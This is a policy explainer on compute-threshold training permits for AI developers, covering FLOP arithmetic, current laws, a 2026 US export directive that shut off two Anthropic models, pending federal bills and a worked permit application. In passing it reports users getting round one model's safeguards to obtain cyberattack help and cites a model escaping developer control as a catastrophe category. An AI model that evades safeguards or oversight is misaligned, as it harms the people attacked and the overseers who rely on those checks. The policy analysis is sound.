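# Training Permits Based on Compute Thresholds: How Many AI Developers Would They Keep Out?

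## What is a training permit, and who would need one?

A training permit is approval that an AI developer must get from a public agency before starting a training run that uses more computation than a limit set by law. Training creates a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the very large collection of numbers that make up the model, to improve its outputs. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of specialised chips for this, for weeks or months.

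Governments have already adopted milder rules based on compute. The European Union's AI Act and US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, both set requirements based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They mainly required developers to notify the authorities and test their models. Under a permit system, developers would also have to wait for approval, which could be refused or come too late to be useful.

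### Computation and speed

AI chips mostly multiply and add decimal numbers, and each such operation is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. The revoked US order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

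FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. It is easy to confuse with FLOP, especially because chip makers write the speed as "FLOPS". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the FLOP used in training to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would keep about half a million of these chips busy for a week.

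A training run begins when the chips start processing the data and ends when the developer has a finished set of parameters. Most developers follow the long main phase (pre-training) with shorter phases that refine the model, and laws differ on whether the compute used in those phases counts toward the threshold.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

A chip that can do 10^15 FLOP/s will never average that speed in a large run, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The share of top speed they achieve is called utilisation. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts it at around 30 to 50% for large runs. At 40%, the chip does 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days (2,160 hours) needs about 32,000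 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3,200 chips for 90 days.

The speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is roughly that of NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but according to a footnote in the datasheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for data in which at least half the numbers are zero. Without it, the speed is half as high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the H800, a sister chip with the same top speed.

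Most buyers no longer order the H100, which dates from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, NVIDIA's newer B300 now makes up most of the AI computing capacity that the company sells. But data centres keep their chips for years. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on the H100's generation in December 2025. The H100 is therefore still relevant to many developers, while newer chips indicate how the number of chips needed will change. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the B300's speed as 4,500 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the 16-bit figure is about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 160 × 10^18 FLOP/s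 for a site with 40,000 chips, or 4 × 10^15 each.

| Chip | Top speed (16-bit), FLOP/s | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 90 days, 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 90 days, 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (the worked example) | 10^15 | 69 million | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| B300 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 31 million | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 17 million | 8,000 | 800 |

All three rows assume 40% utilisation, which is the least certain number in the calculation. At 30% the H100 count rises to 43,000, and at 50% it falls to 26,000. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for the H800, which has slower memory and connections, and that would mean 37,000 to 86,000 chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic roughly halves the number of H100s or B300s needed. A developer can also use half as many chips for twice as long.

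### From publishing a policy to asking permission

Governments can regulate large models through several kinds of duties, which differ in when they must be met and how much power they give the government.

| Duty | When it falls due | What the government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Usually before release | Hold the developer to its own promises |
| Notify | Before or during training | Know that the run is happening |
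| Submit to tests | Once there is a model to test | Learn what the model can do |
| Get approval to release | After training, before customers have it | Keep the model off the market |
| Get approval to train | Before training | Prevent the run |

Real proposals mix these requirements. The 2023 US order required developers to report planned training and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a framework from US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King that combined notice and evaluation with a licence before deployment. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 went further. Developers of smaller models would have to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of larger ones would have to submit a safety plan and get a permit before training or deployment.

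Only a training permit lets the government stop a training run before the model exists. If developers only have to notify the government, they can start training the same day. Testing requires a model, so it happens after most of the money has been spent. A release licence keeps a model from customers, but the finished parameters remain on the developer's servers, where staff can use them and thieves can try to copy them. If the danger comes from public release, a release licence is enough and a training permit is excessive, but if the model's existence is itself dangerous, a release licence comes too late.

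The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the table. A firm that doubts it will get a release licence may never train the model. A rule that makes firms notify the agency, then wait while it can object, is effectively a permit.

### Why regulators count computation

A permit office has to decide who must apply before the model exists, so it cannot test for the abilities that worry regulators, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. But developers know beforehand roughly how much computation they will use. For language models, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A developer who plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on a single pass through 17 trillion tokens can therefore estimate that training will take about 10^26 operations.

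Other people can check afterwards how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies, which rent out chips, already bill by the chip-hour, so they have a record of it. Heim and Koessler point out that these companies can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or its data.

Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, so the 32,000 in the worked example are about 0.2% of it. But few organisations can assemble that many in a single connected block, and a regulator can find a few large blocks more easily than it can find clever ideas or good data. The chips also cost so much that most universities and small companies never come near the threshold, so they would not need a permit.

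The weakness of a compute threshold is that computation is only an indirect measure of danger. Training a model with more computation tends to reduce its errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier, but each of these links is loose. Some models that design molecules or predict protein structures take little computation to train and could still help someone do harm. Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter, and that crude measures should trigger the less burdensome and less final requirements. A training permit is among the most burdensome and final requirements, so by their reasoning computation alone should not determine who receives one. It could still determine who has to apply, if the agency then decides each application on other evidence.

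### The case for a gate and the case against

Supporters of limiting entry argue that an agency can oversee a few developers more closely than many. It could post staff with each of five developers, but with a hundred it would mostly be reading forms. Heim and Koessler expect oversight to grow more costly as cheaper computing brings more and smaller developers above a fixed threshold, and Epoch AI projects that rules of this kind will cover tens to hundreds of models by 2030. Supporters also argue that a developer who expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut its testing short, and that each new entrant adds a rival. Limiting entry would relieve some of that pressure, though it is unclear how much, since two leaders who distrust each other can race as hard as ten. Supporters add that if the most capable models appear first at a few responsible developers, everyone else gains some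 time to build defences before the same abilities spread.

Opponents argue that companies that already have large models would keep both their models and their customers, while a government office would decide who may compete with them. Power over a technology with uses almost everywhere would then rest with a handful of firms and the officials who license them. Customers would have fewer alternatives if they disliked the leaders' prices or terms. Newcomers may also be able to build models for less money. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the experimentation, though they had data on only three companies and call the evidence inconclusive. The standard reply is that a high threshold leaves small firms alone, but a small firm that wanted to grow would need a permit to train a model above the threshold.

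Both arguments depend on how many outsiders could manage such a run, which is unknown. If hardly any could, requiring a permit would add little safety and reduce competition only slightly.

### Entrants, and three ways to lose them

A would-be entrant is an organisation that has not trained a model above the threshold and would try to if no permit were needed. It is screened out if it could have paid for the run and carried it out, but does not do so because of the permit requirement. A university that wants to do a 10^26 run but has no money for one is therefore not screened out. A company that could have done the run is screened out if it trains a smaller model to avoid applying. A leading developer whose next model the agency turns down is not a would-be entrant, because it has already trained a model above the threshold.

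A developer needs money for more than renting 32,000 chips for three months, because it also has to run expensive experiments before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. An outsider with money for the final run alone may have no model worth training, so a count based only on the cost of that run will include some organisations that were never serious candidates.

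A permit most obviously keeps an entrant out when the agency refuses its application. That refusal leaves a record that others can count and a court may be able to review.

Deterrence happens before an organisation applies, when it considers the fees, the lawyers it would need, the safety plan it would have to write and the secrets it might have to disclose, estimates its chances of approval, and decides not to apply. A strict agency could deter so many applicants that it refused almost nobody, and its low refusal rate would make it look lenient.

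The last route is delay, in which a project ends before the agency decides on an application it might well have approved. In the worked example, a developer that has reserved 32,000 chips and must leave them idle for 90 days pays for 69 million chip-hours, as many as the run itself needs. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a run that starts six months late is half as large, relative to the leaders' models, as its planners intended. Investors may not wait that long. An established company is better placed because it can use the waiting chips for other research, while a newcomer that rented them for one run has no other use for them.

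The agency's records would not include developers who were deterred from entering the field. The records would show the effects of delay only in part, as applications that developers withdrew, often without giving a reason.

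## Does any government require permission to train an AI model?

As of early December 2026, none of the main AI jurisdictions (the European Union, the United States, South Korea and China) requires a developer to get approval for a training run because of its size. Several use compute thresholds to decide which developers must publish safety policies, notify an authority, assess risks or report accidents. China controls the release of AI services to its public, but a company there can train a model without permission.

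Licensing had more support a few years ago. In 2023 OpenAI advocated it for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper compares nine frameworks for governing advanced AI, including six US state bills and the EU's code of practice. In all nine, developers write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. CSIS also found that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law.

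### The laws with thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm across the EU market. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since developers plan their computing well ahead, they may give this notice during training, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The Act also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market.

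Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power applies to the model's availability on the market, not to the training run.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report even training runs they were only planning. Its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA was 10^23 FLOP, much lower than its general threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Congress has not passed a replacement since the order was revoked in January 2025.

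California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. CSIS reports that California and New York both dropped mandatory outside checks from their bills before the final versions.

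A newcomer with little revenue could therefore begin a training run of 10^26 FLOP in California without meeting any requirement beforehand. It would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before they began training. It would not have required them to get the state's approval. The shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial parts, and CSIS did not find it in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

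South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, along with other criteria, to determine which developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small amount for a company that can afford such a training run.

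China has no compute threshold. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, the company needs the regulator's acceptance before launch, so the filing works as a licence to release the service. The rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

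| Rule | Trigger | Duty | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify; test; reduce risks | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | Notify; report test results | Before, during and after training | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
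| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish; report incidents | Report by release; incidents usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Publish; report incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish; undergo audits | Yearly audits from 2028 | No shutdown requirement |
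| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | Assess and reduce risks; report results | Throughout the model's life | Corrective orders; fines up to 30 million won |
| China's generative AI rules | Public service able to influence opinion | In practice, get approval to release | Before launch | Suspension of the service |

### How Washington shut off two models without an AI law

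In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, to cut off access to two finished Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release and had given it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was essentially the same model with added safeguards, and it had been available to anyone.

According to the international law firm HSF Kramer, reports circulated within days of Fable 5's release that users could get around its safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell US citizens from other users, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos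 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Access returned on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The Commerce Department acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. US export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export measure could affect a user in California.

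BIS can require a single company to get a licence for a particular product by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first writing a general regulation. NVIDIA has received such letters about chips bound for China. HSF Kramer see the June directive as consistent with BIS's growing use of these letters, and describe it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

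Whether the directive was lawful remains unsettled. The firm cites a Politico report that it may have been unlawful, but Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue, arguing that losing the models had damaged its business.

None of this stopped Anthropic from training. Export controls apply to transfers, and a US company that trains a model in a US data centre and keeps the parameters there transfers nothing to anyone abroad. Anthropic kept both models and remained free to start a larger run immediately. However, if BIS treated an unfinished model as controlled technology, non-citizens on the training staff might need licences to work on it, which could slow a run considerably. There is no sign in the published accounts that BIS tried this.

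Under a US export rule that BIS issued in November 2026, suppliers and data centres need a licence to give Chinese companies remote use of very large amounts of computing power, including for training (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to a training permit now in force. But the supplier or data centre must get the licence, rather than the developer, and the requirement depends on who the customer is and how powerful the data centre is, rather than on the FLOP used in any one training run.

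### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

Ten days before the June directive, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days so officials can check for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, clearance or permits. The administration had considered stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, spoke in the spring of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe".

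On the scale of duties, this testing is voluntary. HSF Kramer doubts that companies can really decline, since one that stays out risks a sudden export control. Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and still got the directive, so taking part doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid one either.

Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and start with a small group of approved organisations. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the final framework was close, but that what counted as a frontier model was still unclear. The administration had still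 not published the framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system for models.

If Conner is right, the United States has something like a release licence, though its criteria are unpublished and no statute authorizes it. The risk that officials will delay a finished model could deter newcomers more than established companies, which already have other models to sell and people in Washington to argue for them.

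### The federal bills

Three proposals would give the US government explicit power over training.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has the broadest backing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July. The sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. All such developers would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on each model when they deploy it. Heavier duties depend on money over the previous three years:

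- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to keep checking whether its safeguards are adequate.

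The government would license these verification organisations but not the developers. A well-funded newcomer with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up.

The power over training is in the section on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

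The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too imminent to wait, the order could come first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

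This is a stop order, so under the FRONTIER Act a training run goes ahead unless the Secretary finds a reason to stop it. Under a permit system, a slow, understaffed or undecided agency holds up the run. The power is therefore best suited to cases where a developer wants to keep training a model that has already behaved dangerously. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not use those outputs to get around it.

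It is less clear whether the Secretary could stop a newcomer's first run halfway, and a court might have to decide. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold an unfinished model may not have reached. But it counts a company as a frontier developer once the company has begun such a run.

The sponsors also intend these orders to be the only way a federal body can restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the June episode, though officials could still argue that an export control serves another purpose.

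Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has confirmed it is circulating among lawmakers, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The News reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Going through a judge would make suspension slower than under the FRONTIER Act and harder to abuse. It would also protect Anthropic from a repeat of June, and the company has an obvious interest in a high bar because the rules would apply to it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft bill would let training begin without permission.

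The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute figure. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

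No permits would be available during the pause. Afterwards, whether developers needed one would depend on the department. The sponsors want "model review processes" that cover development as well as deployment. If a developer had to pass such a review before training, it would be a training permit at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Of the three proposals, only this one could become a permit system without further legislation. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would require a permit outright, but it has remained a proposal.

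### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Bills that have not passed expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

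Other proposals would restrict models with particular abilities instead of setting a compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. A developer would have to judge before training whether its model might fall under the ban, a difficulty that compute thresholds avoid.

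President Trump can veto any of this. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. In September he dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation, and Executive Order 14409 explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. Stop orders have some Republican support, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November. Congress may act on chips sooner, since lawmakers want to add export restrictions, including parts of the Chip Security Act, to the year-end defence bill. A training permit before 2029 would probably require the White House to change its mind or an accident bad enough to win over much of the Republican party.

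## How would a permit system handle an application?

No government accepts applications to train AI models, so this section draws on proposals. Three describe an application process in enough detail to follow: a licensing plan from a campaign group, a model bill from a Washington non-profit, and a Senate bill that has since lapsed. The Senate bill would have required a license to release a model but not to train one, which makes it a useful comparison.

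### Three procedures on paper

The campaign group ControlAI has the simplest plan. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP and have to submit a plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

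Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence to operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. About 100 H100s reach that limit, and at 40% utilisation they would take almost eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would therefore license many facilities too small to host a run that needs a training licence. But the low limit would make it harder for a developer to hide a run by spreading it over many small sites.

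The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that the non-profit offered to Congress. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would create a new agency and sort AI systems by how much concern they raise. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially face no requirements. Above that, developers would register their training plans and test the model every month. Permits would start with "high-concern" systems, those with an ability that could pose a major security risk or those at or very near the frontier.

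If a registered model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks in a monthly test, the developer would have to stop training and report the result. A developer could therefore start without a permit and discover partway through training that it needs one.

The Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws), came from the group of senators led by Mitt Romney whose earlier framework proposed a licence before deployment. Under the bill, the licence applies to deployment, which means giving anyone outside the company access to a model. A Commerce Department official could prohibit deployment, but nobody could prohibit the training run. Developers would still have to follow government standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity during training, and report on how they did so. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley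 and Richard Blumenthal also put its requirement before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| | ControlAI's plan | Center for AI Policy's bill | Romney bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Training; large computing facilities; some applications | Hardware, training, holding the parameters, and release, each separately | Release |
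| Trigger for a developer | 10^25 FLOP | A dangerous ability, or closeness to the frontier | More than 10^26 FLOP, if the model is general-purpose or made for fields such as biology or hacking |
| What the applicant submits | Risk plan with shutdown procedures | Safety plan, forecast of abilities, compute budget, insurance plan | Results of an evaluation that the government designed |
| Who decides | National regulator | Three judges drawn at random | An Under Secretary of Commerce |
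| Deadline | None | 60 days | 90 days, plus 5 to give notice |
| Grounds for refusal | Unmet safety requirements; prohibited abilities | A poor score on the agency's criteria | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer has not reduced enough |
| Exemptions and fast tracks | Automatic approval for minor applications | Two-page form for specialised systems; some fee waivers | None |
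| Conditions during training | Shutdown plan | Audits, security tests or compute limits, as the agency chooses | Red-teaming and cybersecurity standards |
| Appeal | None described | Appeal board, then the courts | New review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Penalties | Loss of licence, deletion of the system, prosecution | 10 to 25 years in prison for the worst offences | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

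The fast track in the Center's bill covers uses such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection and search engines. It is only for systems with a narrow purpose, so it would do little for a start-up that wants to build a general-purpose model. Romney and his co-sponsors wrote that new rules should not bar new entrants, but they gave small companies no exemption.

The Center's bill has lopsided penalties, which thezvi criticises. A developer that trains after being refused a permit commits a felony, while one that uses or improves a frontier model without ever applying commits a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail. A company that expects a refusal might therefore do better not to apply.

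### One start-up's application

Suppose an invented start-up, Fenwick, wants to train a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. It plans to rent 14,000 B300 chips for 90 days.

Under the Romney bill, Fenwick could avoid the process by cutting its data to 16 trillion tokens, which would bring the run down to 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That would still be almost ten times the limit in ControlAI's plan. Under the Center's bill, the outcome would depend on whether the agency considers such a model near the frontier, and the example assumes that it does.

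Under the Center's bill, Fenwick's cloud provider would presumably hold the hardware permit, and Fenwick would apply to train the model and to hold the resulting parameters. Fenwick would state the greatest abilities it intends the model to have, argue that those are safe, and offer a theory of how they will develop. It would also set a maximum compute budget and a schedule, and explain how it would stop the model from escaping, detect intruders and keep the government informed.

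The three judges, with help from private technical evaluators, would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. If Fenwick had already rented its chips, a 60-day wait would leave 20 million chip-hours unused, about two-thirds of what the training run needs. Fenwick could instead rent the chips after approval, but then it might also have to wait for them to become available.

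Fenwick could start training immediately under the Romney bill, but under ControlAI's plan it would first file its risk plan and wait for as long as the regulator took to decide.

**Training.** Fenwick must now follow any conditions attached to its permit. Suppose it forecast that the half-trained model would solve 30% of a set of hacking exercises, but the model solves 50%. Under the Center's bill, Fenwick's application would have included a plan for this situation, which might require it to stop training completely and report to the agency. The president could also suspend its permit by declaring an AI emergency, which could last up to a year without approval from Congress. Under the Romney bill, Fenwick would follow the government's red-teaming standards and could decide for itself whether to continue.

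**Changing the plan.** Halfway through training, Fenwick decides that the model should also handle images. A training permit under the Center's bill covers only the features in the application, so Fenwick needs another permit and may wait another 60 days. It can finish the original model in the meantime, pause, or give up on images. As thezvi points out, the bill doesn't make clear what counts as a feature, so Fenwick's lawyers might advise it to apply even for small changes. The Romney bill requires no approval for a change of plan.

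When Fenwick finishes the model, the Center's bill requires it to get a deployment permit for the final version and a particular set of users. Fenwick cannot usefully apply much earlier, because the permit covers the finished model. Under the Romney bill, Fenwick runs the government's evaluation and sends in the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary may then open a review, must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice, and has five more days to tell Fenwick the result.

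| Step | Center's bill | Romney bill | ControlAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to train | Up to 60 days | 0 | No deadline |
| Training | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Approval of the new feature | Up to 60 days | 0 | No procedure given |
| Approval to release | Up to 60 days | Up to 95 days | No separate release licence |
| Total | Up to 270 days | Up to 185 days | Open-ended |

The totals are for a case in which Fenwick passes every time and stops work during each wait, and officials meet their deadlines. They don't include the weeks it would take to write the applications and run the evaluation.

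The timing of a refusal matters more than the 85-day difference. A company refused under the Center's bill before training loses its preparation costs and perhaps a deposit on the chips, while a company refused under the Romney bill has already paid for the entire run. The second company would get an explanation and technical feedback, and could ask for a new review, which takes up to another 95 days. If that also failed, an appeal to the Secretary could take 90 more. Fenwick would then be 370 days from the start of training with nothing to sell. By that time, the leaders' runs would be four times larger at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimate.

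### What determines how many applicants fail

Two agencies could receive identical applications and refuse very different numbers of them, depending on how the law is written.

The burden of proof probably matters most. Under the Romney bill, an official who wants to stop a release must find that the model poses one of five kinds of risk and that the developer has not done enough about it, so the release can go ahead if the evidence is thin. ControlAI would put the burden on the developer. It argues that nobody should develop a system without a "safety case", a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities, so a developer with thin evidence could not proceed.

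ControlAI would also prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposed federal framework that described early signs of AI speeding up AI development. A regulator that applied ControlAI's prohibition strictly might have to refuse permits to the leading companies as well as the newcomers.

The Center's bill falls between the two. The agency would score each application partly on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. Fenwick, unlike an established company, has no reputation to show. thezvi supports much of the bill but worries that this part gives officials room to lock out newcomers or people they dislike. But if the agency must approve everyone who meets a fixed list of requirements, it has to approve companies that meet them on paper and have no intention of respecting their purpose.

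The Romney bill measures harm by comparing what a person could do with a model to what they could do without any model above the threshold. Suppose Fenwick's model can help someone make a weapon, but no more than a rival's model that is already on sale. Because the comparison ignores the rival's model, Fenwick could fail even though releasing its model would add little danger. A newcomer a year or two behind the leaders would often be in that position.

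#### When the agency misses its deadline

An agency that falls behind must either let developers through without review or keep them waiting. OpenAI's framework, which concerns release, would let them through. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that developers could release a model if the government's testers ran out of time, and that the testers could not block it even if they finished. She concludes that the requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up. Eight days after OpenAI's framework, Anthropic proposed instead that the government be able to block or reverse releases that fail testing.

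The Romney bill also favours the developer when officials are slow. It forbids the release only of models that the Under Secretary has prohibited, so a developer who releases a model before hearing back has not broken a prohibition. A court might have to decide whether a late refusal is still valid. Under the Center's bill, a developer who trains a model before receiving a decision would be breaking the law, because it has no permit. Its drafters foresaw that the agency might lack the capacity to decide within 60 days.

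Suppose an agency receives 40 applications a year and can decide 30. After two years, 20 applicants are in the queue, and a new applicant waits about eight months for its review to begin. If the agency's silence counted as approval, nobody would wait, but ten training runs a year would start without review.

Staffing is likely to be difficult. The Romney bill would give its office $50 million and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The Center's bill would let the agency offer higher pay but bar it from hiring senior staff who had worked at a frontier AI company in the previous three years, which would rule out many of the people who understand large training runs best. A later version, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), would base permits on audits by independent private firms. That would reduce the agency's work, but Khan points out that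 an auditing industry would have to start from scratch. With about five frontier developers, she thinks the government might be faster doing the assessments itself.

#### One permit for each run

A permit could cover a developer for several years, like a driving licence, or a single training run, like planning permission for one building. The Center's bill uses the narrower kind and splits each project into as many as four permits. If an agency approved 90% of applications and decided each one independently, a company that needed four permits would get all of them only 66% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because a company that passes once will probably pass again. But each application would also lengthen the queue and cost the company money through legal fees and delay.

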